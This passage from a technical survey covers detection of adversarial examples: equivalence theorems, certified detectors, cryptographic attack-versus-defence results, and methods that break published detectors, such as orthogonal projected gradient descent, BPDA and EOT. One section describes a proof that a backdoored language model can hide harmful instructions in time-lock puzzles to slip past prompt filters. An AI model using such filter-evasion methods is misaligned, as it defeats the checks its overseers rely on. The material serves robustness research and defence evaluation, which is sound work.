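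The CIFAR-10 detector with a radius of 2.9 comes from Miller and colleagues (2019). If their result were correct, a slow classifier could reach 75% robust accuracy at a radius of 1.45, where the best existing classifier reached 30%. None of the detection papers claimed such a breakthrough. Most had tested their detectors only on fixed attacks that ignored the detector, so the error rates were weak evidence about the worst case.

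The MNIST result is implausible even without the theorem. A radius of 8.9 is larger than the average distance between an image of a digit and the nearest image of a different digit, so an attacker can often replace the image with a genuine picture of another digit, which a detector has no basis to reject.

A modest claim can pass the check and still be wrong. The noise-based detector passed with a claim of 66% at 8/255, but Hosseini and colleagues evaded it almost completely.

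Classifiers have improved since the audit, but not enough to make the larger claims plausible. At 8/255, the best RobustBench entry has 73.7% robust accuracy, about 9 points more than the 64.6% of the kind of network that Tramèr used for comparison. Two of the audited claims for CIFAR-10 detectors, 81% at 20/255 and 80% at 26/255, imply classifiers with those accuracies at 10/255 and 13/255. Either classifier would still top the leaderboard at 8/255, because robust accuracy cannot fall as the radius shrinks. The claim of 75% by Miller and colleagues uses an ℓ2 radius, so the leaderboard's ℓ∞ figures do not translate directly to it. If classifiers had gained the same 9 points at that radius, the best would have about 39%, around half of what was claimed.

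Palumbo and colleagues applied the check to a defence that retrains its network on each batch of possibly attacked test images. The defence reached 73.9% at 8/255, below the 79% that the best classifier reached at 4/255. The comparison is only a rough guide because Tramèr's theorem assumes a detector that stays the same whatever the attacker does.

### How a certified detector works

A certified defence comes with a proof that covers every attack within the radius, including unknown ones. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) defines certified accuracy as the share of test inputs for which a verifier proves robustness. Certified accuracy can never exceed accuracy under a real attack. The two could be close with an exact proof method, but exact methods are too slow for large networks, so developers use approximations that fail to certify some robust inputs.

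Tramèr's second construction is well suited to certified classifiers. The defender tries to prove that there is no different label, instead of searching for one, and rejects the input if the proof fails. A weak proof method causes unnecessary rejections but does not let attacks through, as a weak search would. Wong and Kolter (2017) had already noted in *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope* that their certified classifier could flag every adversarial example in the test set, along with some clean inputs.

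The simplest proof method is interval bound propagation. It starts with the range of values that each pixel can take, from x − ε to x + ε, and calculates a range for every neuron in turn. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) gives the formula for one layer. If the layer's inputs lie between l and u, and W₊ and W₋ are the positive and negative parts of its weights, then its outputs lie between

W₊l + W₋u and W₊u + W₋l

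plus any constant that the layer adds. If a neuron replaces negative values with zero, the method does the same to both ends of its range. The input is certified if the correct class's lead over every other class stays above zero across the final range.

These ranges always include every value a neuron can take, but they are often too wide. Suppose two pixels have values of 0.5 and 0.3 and the attacker can change each by up to 0.1, so the first ranges from 0.4 to 0.6 and the second from 0.2 to 0.4. One neuron adds them and ranges from 0.6 to 1.0. Another subtracts the second from the first and ranges from 0 to 0.4. Suppose also that the correct class's lead is the first neuron minus the second, minus 0.3. The interval method gives a range of −0.1 to 0.7 for the lead, so it cannot certify the input. But the first pixel cancels out, so the lead is twice the second pixel minus 0.3, which is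 never below 0.1. The interval method's range is too wide because it allows the sum to be at its lowest while the difference is at its highest, which would require the first pixel to be 0.4 and 0.6 at once.

*Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023) explains that the errors accumulate from layer to layer. Developers can reduce them by training the network to have a low upper bound on its worst-case loss, which Wu and colleagues' separation proof also requires.

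A tighter method called β-CROWN tracks how each neuron depends on the input, and splits the problem in two wherever a neuron could be positive or negative. N such neurons can produce up to 2ᴺ cases. Baharlouei, Sheikholeslami and colleagues (2022) write in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes* that β-CROWN takes too much computation for large-scale training.

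Sheikholeslami, Lotfi and Kolter (2021), in *Provably robust classification of adversarial examples with detection*, extended the interval method to detectors. They gave the network an extra output, "abstain", with its own logit. If the correct class is y, the abstain class is a, and k is any wrong class, the network has to satisfy

max( Z_y(x′) − Z_k(x′), Z_a(x′) − Z_k(x′) ) ≥ 0

for every x′ within the radius. In other words, a wrong class never has the highest score. The correct class may win at some points and "abstain" at others, so a proof about either one alone could fail. The verifier instead looks for a fixed weighted average of Z_y and Z_a that stays at or above Z_k everywhere. If it finds one, then at each point at least one of the two logits must also be at or above Z_k.

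Their training loss has three parts. The first rewards correct labels under attack, the second either correct labels or abstention under attack, and the third correct labels on clean images. The interval method gives upper bounds for the first two.

### Results for certified detectors

On CIFAR-10, Sheikholeslami and colleagues proved upper bounds on robust error of 63.6% at radius 8/255 and 67.9% at radius 16/255. Tramèr compared the corresponding accuracies with those of a certified classifier from 2020 at half each radius.

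| Detector's radius | Certified detector | Certified classifier at half the radius |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 37% | 39% |
| 16/255 | 32% | 33% |

The first detector figure is 36.4% according to the original abstract. The detector and classifier results are as close as the theorems suggest. Tramèr nevertheless considers the comparison less informative for certified defences. Given unlimited time, a defender could certify any robust classifier by checking every point within the radius, so a slow certified classifier with record accuracy would not be very surprising. The detector and the classifier also both rely on interval bounds, so some of the agreement may come from the weakness of that method.

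Later work used several abstain classes. Baharlouei and colleagues argued that a single abstain output may be unable to catch all the images an attacker can create. They kept the abstain outputs separate because merging them into one would require an extra layer, which loosens the interval bounds. With too many abstain outputs, the network left most of them unused and performed worse than a network with one. They fixed this by adding a penalty for unused outputs.

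They reported certified errors of 57.6% at 8/255 and 62.8% at 16/255, about 5 or 6 points lower than with one abstain class. The network's error on clean images at 16/255 was 66.3%, which can exceed its certified error because the certificate also counts an image as a success if the network rejects the clean version. By Tramèr's definition, its robust accuracy at 16/255 is therefore at most 33.7%, about the same as the 33% of the 2020 classifier at 8/255. Sheikholeslami and colleagues used the same certificate, so their figures may also be slightly too generous. The later paper also lists a success rate of 60.3% for PGD at 8/255. Certified error is an upper bound on the success rate of any attack, so this figure and the 57.6% must come from different networks or different ways of counting.

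Certified networks generally have low clean accuracy. According to *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024), the best accuracy from certified training on CIFAR-10 is typically half that of ordinary training. One certified network on RobustBench has a clean accuracy of 44.7% and a provable robust accuracy of 32.2% at 8/255. Both are less than half the corresponding accuracies of the leading uncertified network.

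The results are better at small ℓ2 radii. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, built a detector on a network with a known Lipschitz constant L, which limits how fast its logits can change as the input changes. Write q for the lead of the network's top class over the runner-up. On a clean image, the correct class leads the wrong one by at least q(x). After a successful attack, the wrong class leads the correct one by q(x̂) or more. The difference between the two logits has therefore changed by at least the sum of the two leads, and the Lipschitz constant limits this change:

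q(x) + q(x̂) ≤ √2 · L · ε

The defender doesn't know q(x), but it cannot be negative, so rejecting every input with a lead below √2·L·ε catches every successful attack. An attacker who wants a larger lead has to change the image more.

The first column of the table below gives the share of clean CIFAR-10 images that this rule rejected. The full guarantee does not apply to the networks in the other columns, which have no known L.

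| ℓ2 radius | Known L, all attacks caught | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10.5% | 29.5% | 7.0% |
| 0.3 | 31.5% | 74.8% | 18.0% |
| 0.5 | 58.5% | 92.7% | 29.8% |

At a radius of 1.0, the certified detector rejected 95% of clean images. Zhang and colleagues compared it with a detector that rejects images whose certified radius is below ε. That detector rejected 59% at 0.3. Under the paper's formulas, the two detectors apply the same test, so the advantage must come from how each calculates the radius.

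Their guarantee is stricter than Tramèr's definition requires, because it also covers attacks on images that the detector would reject when clean, which already count as failures under that definition. For images accepted when clean, half the threshold is enough, because if the clean and attacked images both have leads above half of √2·L·ε, the sum of those leads violates the inequality. The threshold that rejects 58.5% of clean images would then protect the accepted ones up to a radius of 1.0.

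A certified classifier can serve as a detector in the same way. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) cites 78.1% as the best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 radius of 0.141. By Tramèr's second theorem, this gives a detector with a robust accuracy of at least 78.1% at a radius of 0.282, without new training. Zhang and colleagues' detector accepts only 68.5% of clean images at 0.3, and the network may mislabel some of those. Part of the difference comes from their stricter guarantee.

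For ordinary networks, where no useful L is known, Zhang and colleagues estimated L by running their own attack on each input. The estimate cancels out of the formula for the simpler of their two detectors, which therefore just searches within ε for a different label and rejects the input if it finds one. This is Tramèr's second construction with twice the search radius and ten attack steps instead of an exhaustive search.

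On the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, this detector and a more elaborate one rejected every successful attack in the tests. For between 62% and 83% of those attacks, the estimate was high enough to guarantee the rejection. But checking this requires the clean image, so a defender who has only the attacked image can't tell whether the guarantee applies. The paper's adaptive attack, which got past the simpler detector on at most 2.8% of ImageNet images, maximised the lead of the wrong class and did not directly try to make the defender's search fail.

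### Patches and other attacks without a metric

Both theorems assume that a metric measures the size of an attack. Patch attacks, such as a sticker on a road sign, often don't fit this assumption. They can change everything inside a small area but leave the rest of the image alone. Researchers usually measure a patch by the number of adjoining pixels it covers, which does not obey the triangle inequality. On a 32 × 32 image, two 5 × 5 patches in opposite corners change 25 pixels each, but a single square patch that covers both must cover all 1,024 pixels.

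The search in the first construction starts from the attacked image and could reach an image that differs from the clean one by two separate patches. A detector that withstands only one patch has no guarantee on such an image. The same proof works if the detector withstands any two patches, and the slow classifier then withstands any one. Detectors for patch attacks therefore can't be checked by looking up the best classifier at half the patch size.

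## Proofs about attackers and defenders with limited computing power

Tramèr's theorems don't account for running time, so they don't show whether detection or recovery gets easier when both sides have limited resources. Other theorists have studied games that limit what each side can compute or how much data it sees. These games also drop the perturbation radius, so the attacker may submit any input. The defender can win some of them, usually by having far more resources than the attacker or by holding something back until the attack arrives.

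### Rejecting inputs after seeing the whole batch

In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) proved a guarantee that holds even against an attacker with unlimited computing power who knows the classifier, the training data and the defender's algorithm. The defender's only advantage is seeing all the unlabeled test inputs before deciding which to reject.

A one-dimensional example shows why this helps. Suppose each input is a number, which is abnormal if it lies inside some unknown interval and normal otherwise, and all the training examples happen to be normal. The obvious classifier answers "normal" everywhere. The abnormal interval must lie in a gap between neighbouring training examples, but it could be any gap, and nearly every new input falls in one, so a defender who judges inputs one at a time has to accept them all or reject nearly all of them. An attacker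 who knows the interval can send only abnormal inputs, all of which the classifier gets wrong. But those inputs all fall in one gap, so a defender who sees them as a batch can reject every gap that holds more than k test inputs. The classifier then makes at most k errors.

The general algorithm, Rejectron, works for any set of two-class classifiers that contains the correct labelling rule:

1. Train a classifier h that makes no errors on the n training examples.
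2. Look for another classifier in the set that agrees with h on every training example but disagrees with it on as many accepted test inputs as possible.
3. If the two disagree on more than a share ε of the test inputs, reject every input on which they disagree and return to step 2.
4. Otherwise stop, and let h label the remaining inputs.

If h mislabelled more than a fraction ε of the test inputs and the defender had accepted them, the correct rule would be a classifier of the kind step 2 looks for, so the algorithm would not have stopped. The algorithm also never rejects a training example. Clean test inputs come from the same source as the training examples, so it rejects few of them if the set of classifiers is simple enough.

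The measure of simplicity is the VC dimension d, the largest number of points that the classifiers in the set can label in every possible way. It is 2 for intervals on a line. With n training examples and n test inputs, the following bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

ε* = √((2d/n)·log₂(2n)) + (1/n)·log₂(1/δ)

The bound ε* limits both the share of test inputs that the defender accepts and mislabels and the share of original, unaltered test inputs that the defender would reject. With d = 10 and a million examples, ε* is about 2%. With the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 and the same d, it is about 8%, and it passes 100% once d exceeds about 1,500. Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues (2024) note in *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* that bounds of this kind are ineffective for deep networks because these networks can represent too many different labellings.

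The guarantee is also better suited to a defender who wants to limit the number of errors than to one who can't tolerate a single error. An error rate of 2% on a million inputs allows 20,000 wrong answers, and an attacker may need only one. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that for some sets of classifiers, no algorithm can guarantee that the error and rejection rates add up to less than the order of √(d/n), where n is the smaller of the numbers of training and test inputs, so the guarantee is weak for small batches. If the best classifier in the set errs on 1% of inputs, no algorithm can guarantee that both rates stay below about 3.5%.

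A simplified version of the defence trained a second classifier to tell test inputs from training inputs and rejected whatever clearly belonged to the test set. In a test on handwritten letters, the attacker found one misclassified example of each of eight letters and made 3,000 copies of each, slightly changing a single pixel every time. These copies formed half of the test set. SelectiveNet, a network trained to abstain when unsure, had an error rate of 76.8% on this set and 0.02% on ordinary letters. The simplified defence made few errors and rejected few ordinary letters. However, thousands of near-identical copies are easy to detect, and the attacker did not try to vary them beyond that one pixel.

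### Detecting an attack or answering it correctly

Gluch and Goldwasser (2025), in *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, compared two kinds of defence, detection and mitigation, in a game with three moves. A trainer publishes a model, an attacker studies it and sends an input, and a defender responds. In detection, the defender either flags the input or lets the model's answer stand. In mitigation, the defender may also substitute a better answer. Neither defender may flag many ordinary inputs.

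For classification, they proved that a task can be defended by detection exactly when it can be defended by mitigation. A detector counts as mitigation because a mitigating defender may also flag inputs. To turn mitigation into detection, the defender computes the substitute label and flags the input if that label differs from the model's. Each input has only one correct label, so a correct substitute will differ from the model's label whenever the model is wrong.

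This reduction is fast, unlike Tramèr's, which halves the radius. But its result is weaker, because a mitigating defender may refuse to answer, while Tramèr's classifier must answer every input. The equivalence therefore doesn't turn a detector into a method of recovery.

Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2026) is a revised version of the same paper, with a third author, new definitions and new results. Its definitions measure each party's computing power by the size of the circuit that carries out the party's computation, which is roughly the running time.

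A transferable attack produces inputs that every defender below a given size often gets wrong and can't tell apart from ordinary inputs. In an adversarial defence, the defender publishes a model and a rule for flagging inputs before the attack. Against every attacker below a given size, either the model answers most of the attacker's inputs correctly or the rule flags them at a different rate from ordinary inputs. In an active adversarial defence, the defender may also compute a new answer after the input arrives.

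### Either an attack or a defence

Głuch and colleagues proved that every learnable classification task has a transferable attack, an adversarial defence or a watermark (a hidden behaviour that a trainer can plant in a model and others can't remove). The 2026 revision showed, without needing the watermark option, that if the stronger side has roughly the square of the weaker side's resources, every learnable task has an attack that fools all weaker defenders unnoticed, a defence that holds against all weaker attackers, or both.

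The exact terms are weaker than this summary suggests. Suppose a learner of size about √S can reach an error of 1%, ignoring logarithmic factors. Then at least one of two things exists:

- An attack of size about S makes every defender of size about √S err at least 10% of the time, while the rate at which the defender flags inputs changes by less than 1 percentage point.
- A defence of size about S, plus the cost of running the model, faces any attacker of size about √S. Either the model errs on less than 25% of the attacker's inputs, or the flagging rate changes by at least 0.005 percentage points.

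A change of 0.005 percentage points is one flag in 20,000 inputs. The definition also doesn't limit how often the rule flags ordinary inputs, so a "defence" in this sense could have very low robust accuracy with detection. And the proof guarantees success for only half of all input lengths.

The proof treats the contest as a zero-sum game in which each side picks a circuit of size s. The defender scores points for labeling inputs correctly and for flags that separate attacked inputs from ordinary ones. Von Neumann's min-max theorem implies that the game has a value that each side can guarantee by choosing at random among its circuits. Lipton and Young showed that choosing among only about s·log s circuits does nearly as well. A single circuit containing all of them has size about s², ignoring logarithmic factors, which causes the quadratic gap.

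If the value is low, the attackers' mixture is a transferable attack, and if it is high, the defenders' mixture, B, provides the defence. The defender publishes an ordinary trained model f and secretly tosses a coin. On heads, the defender flags whatever B flags, and on tails, the defender flags inputs that B and f label differently.

Suppose f errs on 2% of ordinary inputs and 40% of attacked ones, while B errs on 3% and 10%. The two disagree on at most 5% of ordinary inputs but at least 30% of attacked ones, so the second check shows a clear difference. If B also errs often on the attacked inputs, the high value of the game ensures that B's own flags separate them from ordinary ones.

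### Why secrets help, and what they cost

The attacker moves after seeing the model and the flagging rule, but not the coin toss or B's random choices. An attacker who knew those too might easily find an input that passes the resulting check. Without them, the attacker needs an input that does well against the whole mixture, and the value of the game limits how well any small attacker can do. This follows Kerckhoffs's principle, with the random numbers as the secret key. The theorem doesn't cover a white-box attacker who has every stored value, including these numbers.

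The proof also doesn't cover an attacker who can probe the defence, because in this game the attacker submits once and sees no flags beforehand. The defender draws the secret numbers during training and reuses them, so someone who could send many inputs and see which ones are rejected might learn enough to get around the rule.

Głuch and colleagues offer a rule of thumb that about T² operations are enough to build a defence against an attacker limited to T operations, whenever one exists. If the attacker spends one second on a chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, the defender would need some 30 million years on the same chip. Defences for particular tasks may need far less computation, but the general proof shows only that a suitable circuit exists and gives no practical way to find it.

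### Constructed tasks and image classifiers

The dichotomy needs no cryptographic assumption, but the examples of transferable attacks in these papers do. The simplest, from the 2026 revision, uses public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt a message but only the holder of a secret key can read it. Each input consists of a public key, a plain bit and an encrypted bit, and the correct label is the encrypted bit. In ordinary inputs the two bits match, so a model can get the label right by copying the plain bit. The attacker chooses the plain bit at random. A defender who can't break the encryption is then wrong half the time and can't detect the attack. Głuch and colleagues had needed fully homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted data without decrypting it and probably requires a stronger assumption.

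The same trick works on any learnable two-class task. A designer adds an encrypted bit, normally 0, to each input and reverses the correct label when the bit is 1. An image task altered this way has a transferable attack. This doesn't tell us whether ordinary image classification has one, because its labels don't depend on an encrypted bit.

There are reasons to doubt that classifying natural photographs has a transferable attack, at least against large defenders. People label most attacked photographs correctly, so a circuit big enough to imitate human vision would too. A transferable attack on such photographs could therefore fool only defenders smaller than that circuit. Głuch and colleagues also proved that any task with a transferable attack can be used to build a basic cryptographic tool, and it isn't obvious how to build one from natural photographs.

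The known defences cover much simpler tasks. When numbers are labelled by whether they exceed an unknown threshold, the defender can flag any input on which two thresholds that fit the training data disagree. If the learner reaches an error of 1% with 99% probability, this method flags at most 3% of ordinary inputs. It can check inputs one at a time, and it works however much computing power the attacker has. With richer sets of classifiers, such as the intervals above, the classifiers that fit the training data may disagree on nearly every input.

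### Computing after the input arrives

The gap between detection and mitigation appears in generative tasks, where one question can have many valid answers. The 2025 version proved this for a task where data is scarce, and the 2026 revision added a task where computing time is scarce.

In the second task, each question contains the state of a long calculation after ℓ steps, with a short certificate that the state is correct. The calculation has no substantial shortcut. A valid answer gives the state at least √ℓ steps later, with its own certificate, so the answer can serve as a new, harder question. Most ordinary questions have a small ℓ, and half of them are encrypted.

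Suppose the trainer can run about a million steps. The attacker asks the published model an easy question, then uses each answer as the next question. Each round raises √ℓ by about a half, so after about 2,000 rounds ℓ passes the million steps that the trainer could run. At some point along the way, the model fails. The attacker then encrypts the question it failed on, and the flagging rule can't distinguish that question from an easy one.

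An active defence can handle the same question. The question already contains the state after a million steps, so the defender needs to run only another thousand, and homomorphic encryption lets the defender do so without reading the question. Unlike a published model, which must be ready for every question in advance, the active defender has to answer only the question it receives and can build on the attacker's work.

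However, the better answer doesn't show that the model made an error, because two different answers may both be valid and the defender can't check an encrypted one. The task therefore has neither an adversarial defence nor a transferable attack at these resource levels. It is not known whether every learnable generative task has one or the other at a quadratic gap, or whether the dichotomy for classification still holds at a smaller gap.

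In the data-based task, questions require proof of having seen many digital signatures, which parties can collect only from examples. According to the revision, a defender who trains on K examples and later draws about √K fresh ones can answer any attacker who sees at most K/4 examples. No model published after training on K examples can withstand an attacker who sees slightly more than √K. The 2025 version stated that a constant number of examples was enough for the attacker.

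Both separations use artificial tasks and depend on several strong assumptions, including a special form of homomorphic encryption. They also don't carry over to image classifiers. Each image has only one correct label, so a defender can use a late answer to check the published one. The revision uses this to convert any active defence for classification into an ordinary adversarial defence of about the same total size.

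### Limits of input filters

Many developers put a filter in front of a language model to reject harmful prompts, and want the filter to use much less computing power than the model. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved that no such filter can protect every model. Their theorem applies to any language model and any source of innocent prompts varied enough that a filter can't list them all. It assumes there is a secure time-lock puzzle, which its creator can make quickly but nobody else can solve without a long series of steps. The model can then be modified to obey harmful instructions hidden in innocent-looking text while behaving like the original on almost all innocent prompts. No filter that runs much faster than the modified model can reliably tell the attacker's prompts from innocent ones.

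The puzzle is to start with a number r and square it t times, each time keeping only the remainder after division by n = p·q, where p and q are secret primes. Take p = 7, q = 11, r = 2 and t = 10. Someone who knows only n = 77 computes 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16 in turn. The attacker, who knows the primes, can reduce the exponent 2¹⁰ to its remainder after division by (p − 1)(q − 1) = 60, which is 4, and then compute 2⁴ = 16 directly. With large primes and a large t, the difference in the amount of computation becomes enormous.

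The attacker uses the puzzle's solution as a key to encrypt a harmful instruction. The puzzle and the encrypted text look like random bits, so the attacker uses them in place of random numbers in a program that writes innocent prompts. The modified model recovers the bits from the prompt, solves the puzzle, decrypts the instruction and carries it out. A filter without time to solve the puzzle can't distinguish this prompt from an innocent one.

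Ordinary models do not look for puzzles in their prompts, and Ball and colleagues accept that their model may be contrived. But they note that contrived weaknesses have become real before, as in 2016, when thieves used a flaw once thought theoretical to steal over $60 million from programs on the Ethereum network. The theorem rules out only a filter that works for every model. A filter might still work if it relies on known properties of a particular model, or if it has as much computing power as the model. If a developer has a filter that powerful, they ask, why would the developer still need the untrusted model?

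If the model and the attacker share a secret key, any polynomial-time filter fails, even one slower than the model. This result requires a model built to cooperate with the attacker. Another theorem covers filters that rewrite prompts instead of rejecting them, much as some defences alter an image before classifying it. To defeat these filters, the attacker needs a text watermark that survives every edit the filter may make. Fully provable watermarks of this kind do not yet exist, so the theorem applies only to limited classes of edits.

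## How test attacks on detectors are built, and how tests have misled

Nobody can compute the worst possible input for a large network and its detector, so researchers build the strongest attack they can and count how often it succeeds. A low success rate may mean that the detector is strong or that the attack was weak. When other researchers have re-tested published detectors, they have usually found that the original attack was weak.

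### Two goals at once

An attack on a classifier with a detector has to produce a wrong label and get the detector to accept the input. Let m be the highest logit among the other classes minus the logit of the attacker's target class, so m is negative when the target class has the highest logit. Let g be the detector's score, which is negative when the detector accepts the input. The attacker needs both m and g to be negative. The obvious method is to minimise m + λg, where λ sets the weight of the detector's score.

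This can fail even if the search finds the lowest possible sum. Suppose the attacker can reach three inputs:

| Input | m | g | Result | Sum at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | −5 | accepted, but not as the target class | −4 |
| B | −5 | +1 | target class, but rejected | −4 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.5 | successful attack | −1 |

Only C succeeds, but A and B have lower sums. Changing the weight λ doesn't help, because C's sum is lower than A's only if λ is below 1/3 and lower than B's only if λ is above 3.

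Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, call this perturbation waste. The search can change the image only by a limited amount, and it uses too much of that pushing one number far below zero, which gains nothing, and leaves too little for the other. They add that the best weight for the end of the search may be wrong at the start, so the attacker might have to adjust it along the way.

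Attacks on a classifier alone don't have this problem. Besides staying within the radius, they only need to fool the classifier, and PGD enforces the radius by moving stray pixels back inside it. There is no equally simple way to move an image back into the region a detector accepts.

### Choosing the loss

One remedy is to stop rewarding progress beyond what the attack needs. If the attacker instead minimises max(m, 0) + max(g, 0), A and B score 1 and C scores 0. Carlini and Wagner used a similar floor in their 2017 study of ten detectors, when attacking one that measures how typical the network's final-layer values are for the predicted class. Their penalty fell to zero once the attacked image looked more typical than half of the training images. They also split the search into two phases, first finding a wrong label and then removing whatever triggered the detector, so that each phase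 could have its own weight.

The scale of the loss matters too. Carlini and Wagner attacked a detector that was a separate network, with an output D that was positive for "attacked". They merged it with the original network into one classifier with an extra class, whose logit was (D + 1) × (the highest ordinary logit). If the highest ordinary logit is 8, the extra class gets 12 when D is 0.5, so the input is labeled as attacked, but only 6 when D is −0.25, so the input gets an ordinary label. An ordinary attack on the merged classifier then evades both networks at once, and because the formula is nearly linear, its values stay in a range that gradient descent can handle.

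The same trick failed on a detector that uses dropout, which switches off random neurons. The detector runs the network 30 times with different neurons off and flags the input if the answers vary. It still caught 60% of the images made by attacking the merged classifier. Carlini and Wagner attributed the failure to the detector's use of probabilities, which vary over many orders of magnitude, whereas their earlier attacks had used logits. They then dropped the detector's formula and attacked several copies of the network at once, each with a different fixed set of neurons off. If every copy gives the same wrong answer, there is little variation to detect. This attack succeeded 98% of the time. If they had stopped after the first attempt, they would have concluded that the detector catches most white-box attacks.

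### Alternating between goals and projecting gradients

Bryniarski and colleagues removed the weight λ. Each step of their attack is chosen to lower the classifier's loss if the classifier doesn't yet output the target class, and otherwise to lower the detector's score.

Alternating can still stall if the two gradients point in nearly opposite directions, because each step then undoes the one before. Their second version therefore removes from each step the part that would affect the other goal. If a is the gradient of the classifier's loss and b is the gradient of the detector's score, the attack replaces a with

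a⊥ = a − (a·b / b·b) b

which is at right angles to b. When it is the detector's turn, the attack swaps the roles of a and b.

If an image has only two pixels, with a = (5, 1) and b = (−1, 1), then a·b = −4 and b·b = 2, so a⊥ = (5, 1) + 2 × (−1, 1) = (3, 3). For the detector step, a·a = 26, so b⊥ = (−1, 1) + (4/26) × (5, 1), or about (−0.23, 1.15). The table shows the approximate effect of moving the image by 0.1 times each vector, in the direction that lowers the loss.

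| Step along | Change in classifier's loss | Change in detector's score |
|---|---|---|
| a, classifier only | −2.6 | +0.4 |
| a + b, summed loss | −2.2 | +0.2 |
| a⊥ | −1.8 | 0 |
| b, detector only | +0.4 | −0.2 |
| b⊥ | 0 | −0.14 |

A projected step makes slower progress toward one goal but doesn't set back the other. This holds exactly only for very small steps, because the gradients change as the image changes. If the gradients were exactly opposite, the projection would be zero and the search would stop, but this is unlikely in an image with thousands of pixel values.

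Bryniarski and colleagues tested their attack on four published detectors that nobody had yet broken. They ran both versions against three, but only the projected version against the fourth, a slow detector that examines differences between neighbouring pixels. They chose the target class at random for each image, which makes the attack harder than accepting any wrong label, and let each detector reject 5% of clean images. The table gives success rates at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.01, with their best result for each detector in the last column.

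| What the detector looks for | Original test | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| Traces of "trapdoors" planted in training to lure attacks | 2% | 100% |
| Unusual activity in the network's dense layers | at most 13% | 83% |
| Disagreement with a second network that sees a transformed image | at most 9% | 93% |
| Unusual differences between neighbouring pixels | 3% | 99% |

At a radius of about 8/255, the attack succeeded every time against all four detectors. For the pixel-difference detector, Bryniarski and colleagues trained a small neural network on the same statistics instead of rebuilding the published ensemble of classifiers, so this result is stronger evidence about the statistics than about the original detector.

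Projection sometimes did worse than plain alternation. Against the dense-layer detector at the smaller radius, it succeeded 37% of the time, compared with 83% for alternation. Bryniarski and colleagues warn against applying their attack blindly to new defences. Developers can also use such attacks to train detectors. *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024) describes a detector trained on images optimised to evade it, in the same min-max form as adversarial training.

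### Random defences and steps without a gradient

Some defences alter the image in a way that has no useful gradient. Suppose a defence rounds each pixel to the nearest tenth. A pixel at 0.52 becomes 0.5, and a tiny change to it has no effect on the output, so the gradient is zero and PGD can't use it to decide how to change the pixel. In backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), the attacker runs the real rounding when classifying the image but computes the gradient as if the rounding did nothing. If this gradient favours brightening the pixel, the attacker can brighten it past 0.55, where the rounded value jumps to 0.6 and the classifier's input changes.

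Other defences add random noise or make random changes to the network. The gradient then differs from run to run, and an attacker who follows a single run may go the wrong way. The remedy, expectation over transformation (EOT), is to average the gradient over n random draws:

∇E[f_r(x)] ≈ (1/n) Σ ∇f_rᵢ(x)

For example, suppose the true gradient for one pixel is 1 and the noise in each draw is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3. A single draw has the wrong sign about 37% of the time. The average of 100 draws has a standard deviation of 0.3 and has the wrong sign less than 0.1% of the time.

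A defence has "obfuscated gradients" if it makes the gradient useless to an attacker but leaves the adversarial examples in place. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences from one machine-learning conference, all said to be secure against white-box attacks but without proof, and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients.

The same methods still work on current systems. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested simple defences for AI agents that read screenshots of shopping pages. Under attacks that ignored the defence, accuracy was 40.0% with JPEG compression and 39.6% with added noise. Accuracy fell to 8.3% when the attacker used BPDA against the compression, and to 12.1% when the attacker averaged over only two noise draws per step. The test covered only 60 pages, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the drops are far larger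 than the margin of error.

### The study of ten detectors

Carlini and Wagner chose the first seven papers that proposed ways to detect adversarial examples, which contained ten detectors. They tested the detectors on MNIST and CIFAR-10 against three kinds of attacker: one who doesn't know about the detector, a white-box attacker, and one who knows the detector's design and how the defender trained it but not the resulting parameters. Seven of the detectors had no public code, so Carlini and Wagner rebuilt those seven.

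Robustness here is the average ℓ2 change needed for a successful attack. In the table, "none" means an informed attacker needs no more change than against an ordinary network.

| Detector | Attacker unaware of it | Extra change needed by a white-box attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Extra "attacked" class in the classifier | caught 98.5% on MNIST | 10% on MNIST, under 5% on CIFAR-10 |
| Separate network that sees the image | caught 98% on MNIST | 13% on MNIST, under 5% on CIFAR-10 |
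| Separate network that sees inner layers | caught 81% on CIFAR-10, with 28% false positives | 34% on CIFAR-10 |
| Principal components of the pixels | worked on MNIST only | none |
| Classifier that sees only the main components | no result given | none |
| Principal components of inner layers | caught 62% on MNIST, with 37% false positives | none |
| Statistical test on a whole set of images | failed on both | none |
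| Typicality of final-layer values | worked on MNIST only | 86% on MNIST, none on CIFAR-10 |
| Disagreement under dropout | caught 75% on MNIST, 95% on CIFAR-10 | 80% on MNIST, about 400% on CIFAR-10 |
| Blurring before classification | corrected 80% of low-confidence attacks | none |

Five detectors therefore added no robustness against a tailored attack, and three added a little. Carlini and Wagner summarise the other two as helping only on simple datasets. That fits the typicality detector but understates the benefit of dropout, which had its largest effect on CIFAR-10. They write elsewhere that dropout was the only defence they did not completely break, although the attacked CIFAR-10 images still looked unchanged to people.

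Attackers who didn't know the detector's parameters were only slightly hindered. When attacker and defender each trained on half of the MNIST images, attacks on the extra-class detector transferred 98% of the time and needed 4% more change to the image than attacks transferred between undefended networks. In an earlier draft, Carlini and Wagner said they built their attacks to succeed even against a defender who rejects half of all clean images, a rate no real service could accept.

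Many of the original papers had tested only weak attacks. The inner-layer network caught 99% of the images made by two simple methods, one of which takes a single gradient step. It did much worse against Carlini and Wagner's iterative attack, even when the attack was not designed to evade the detector.

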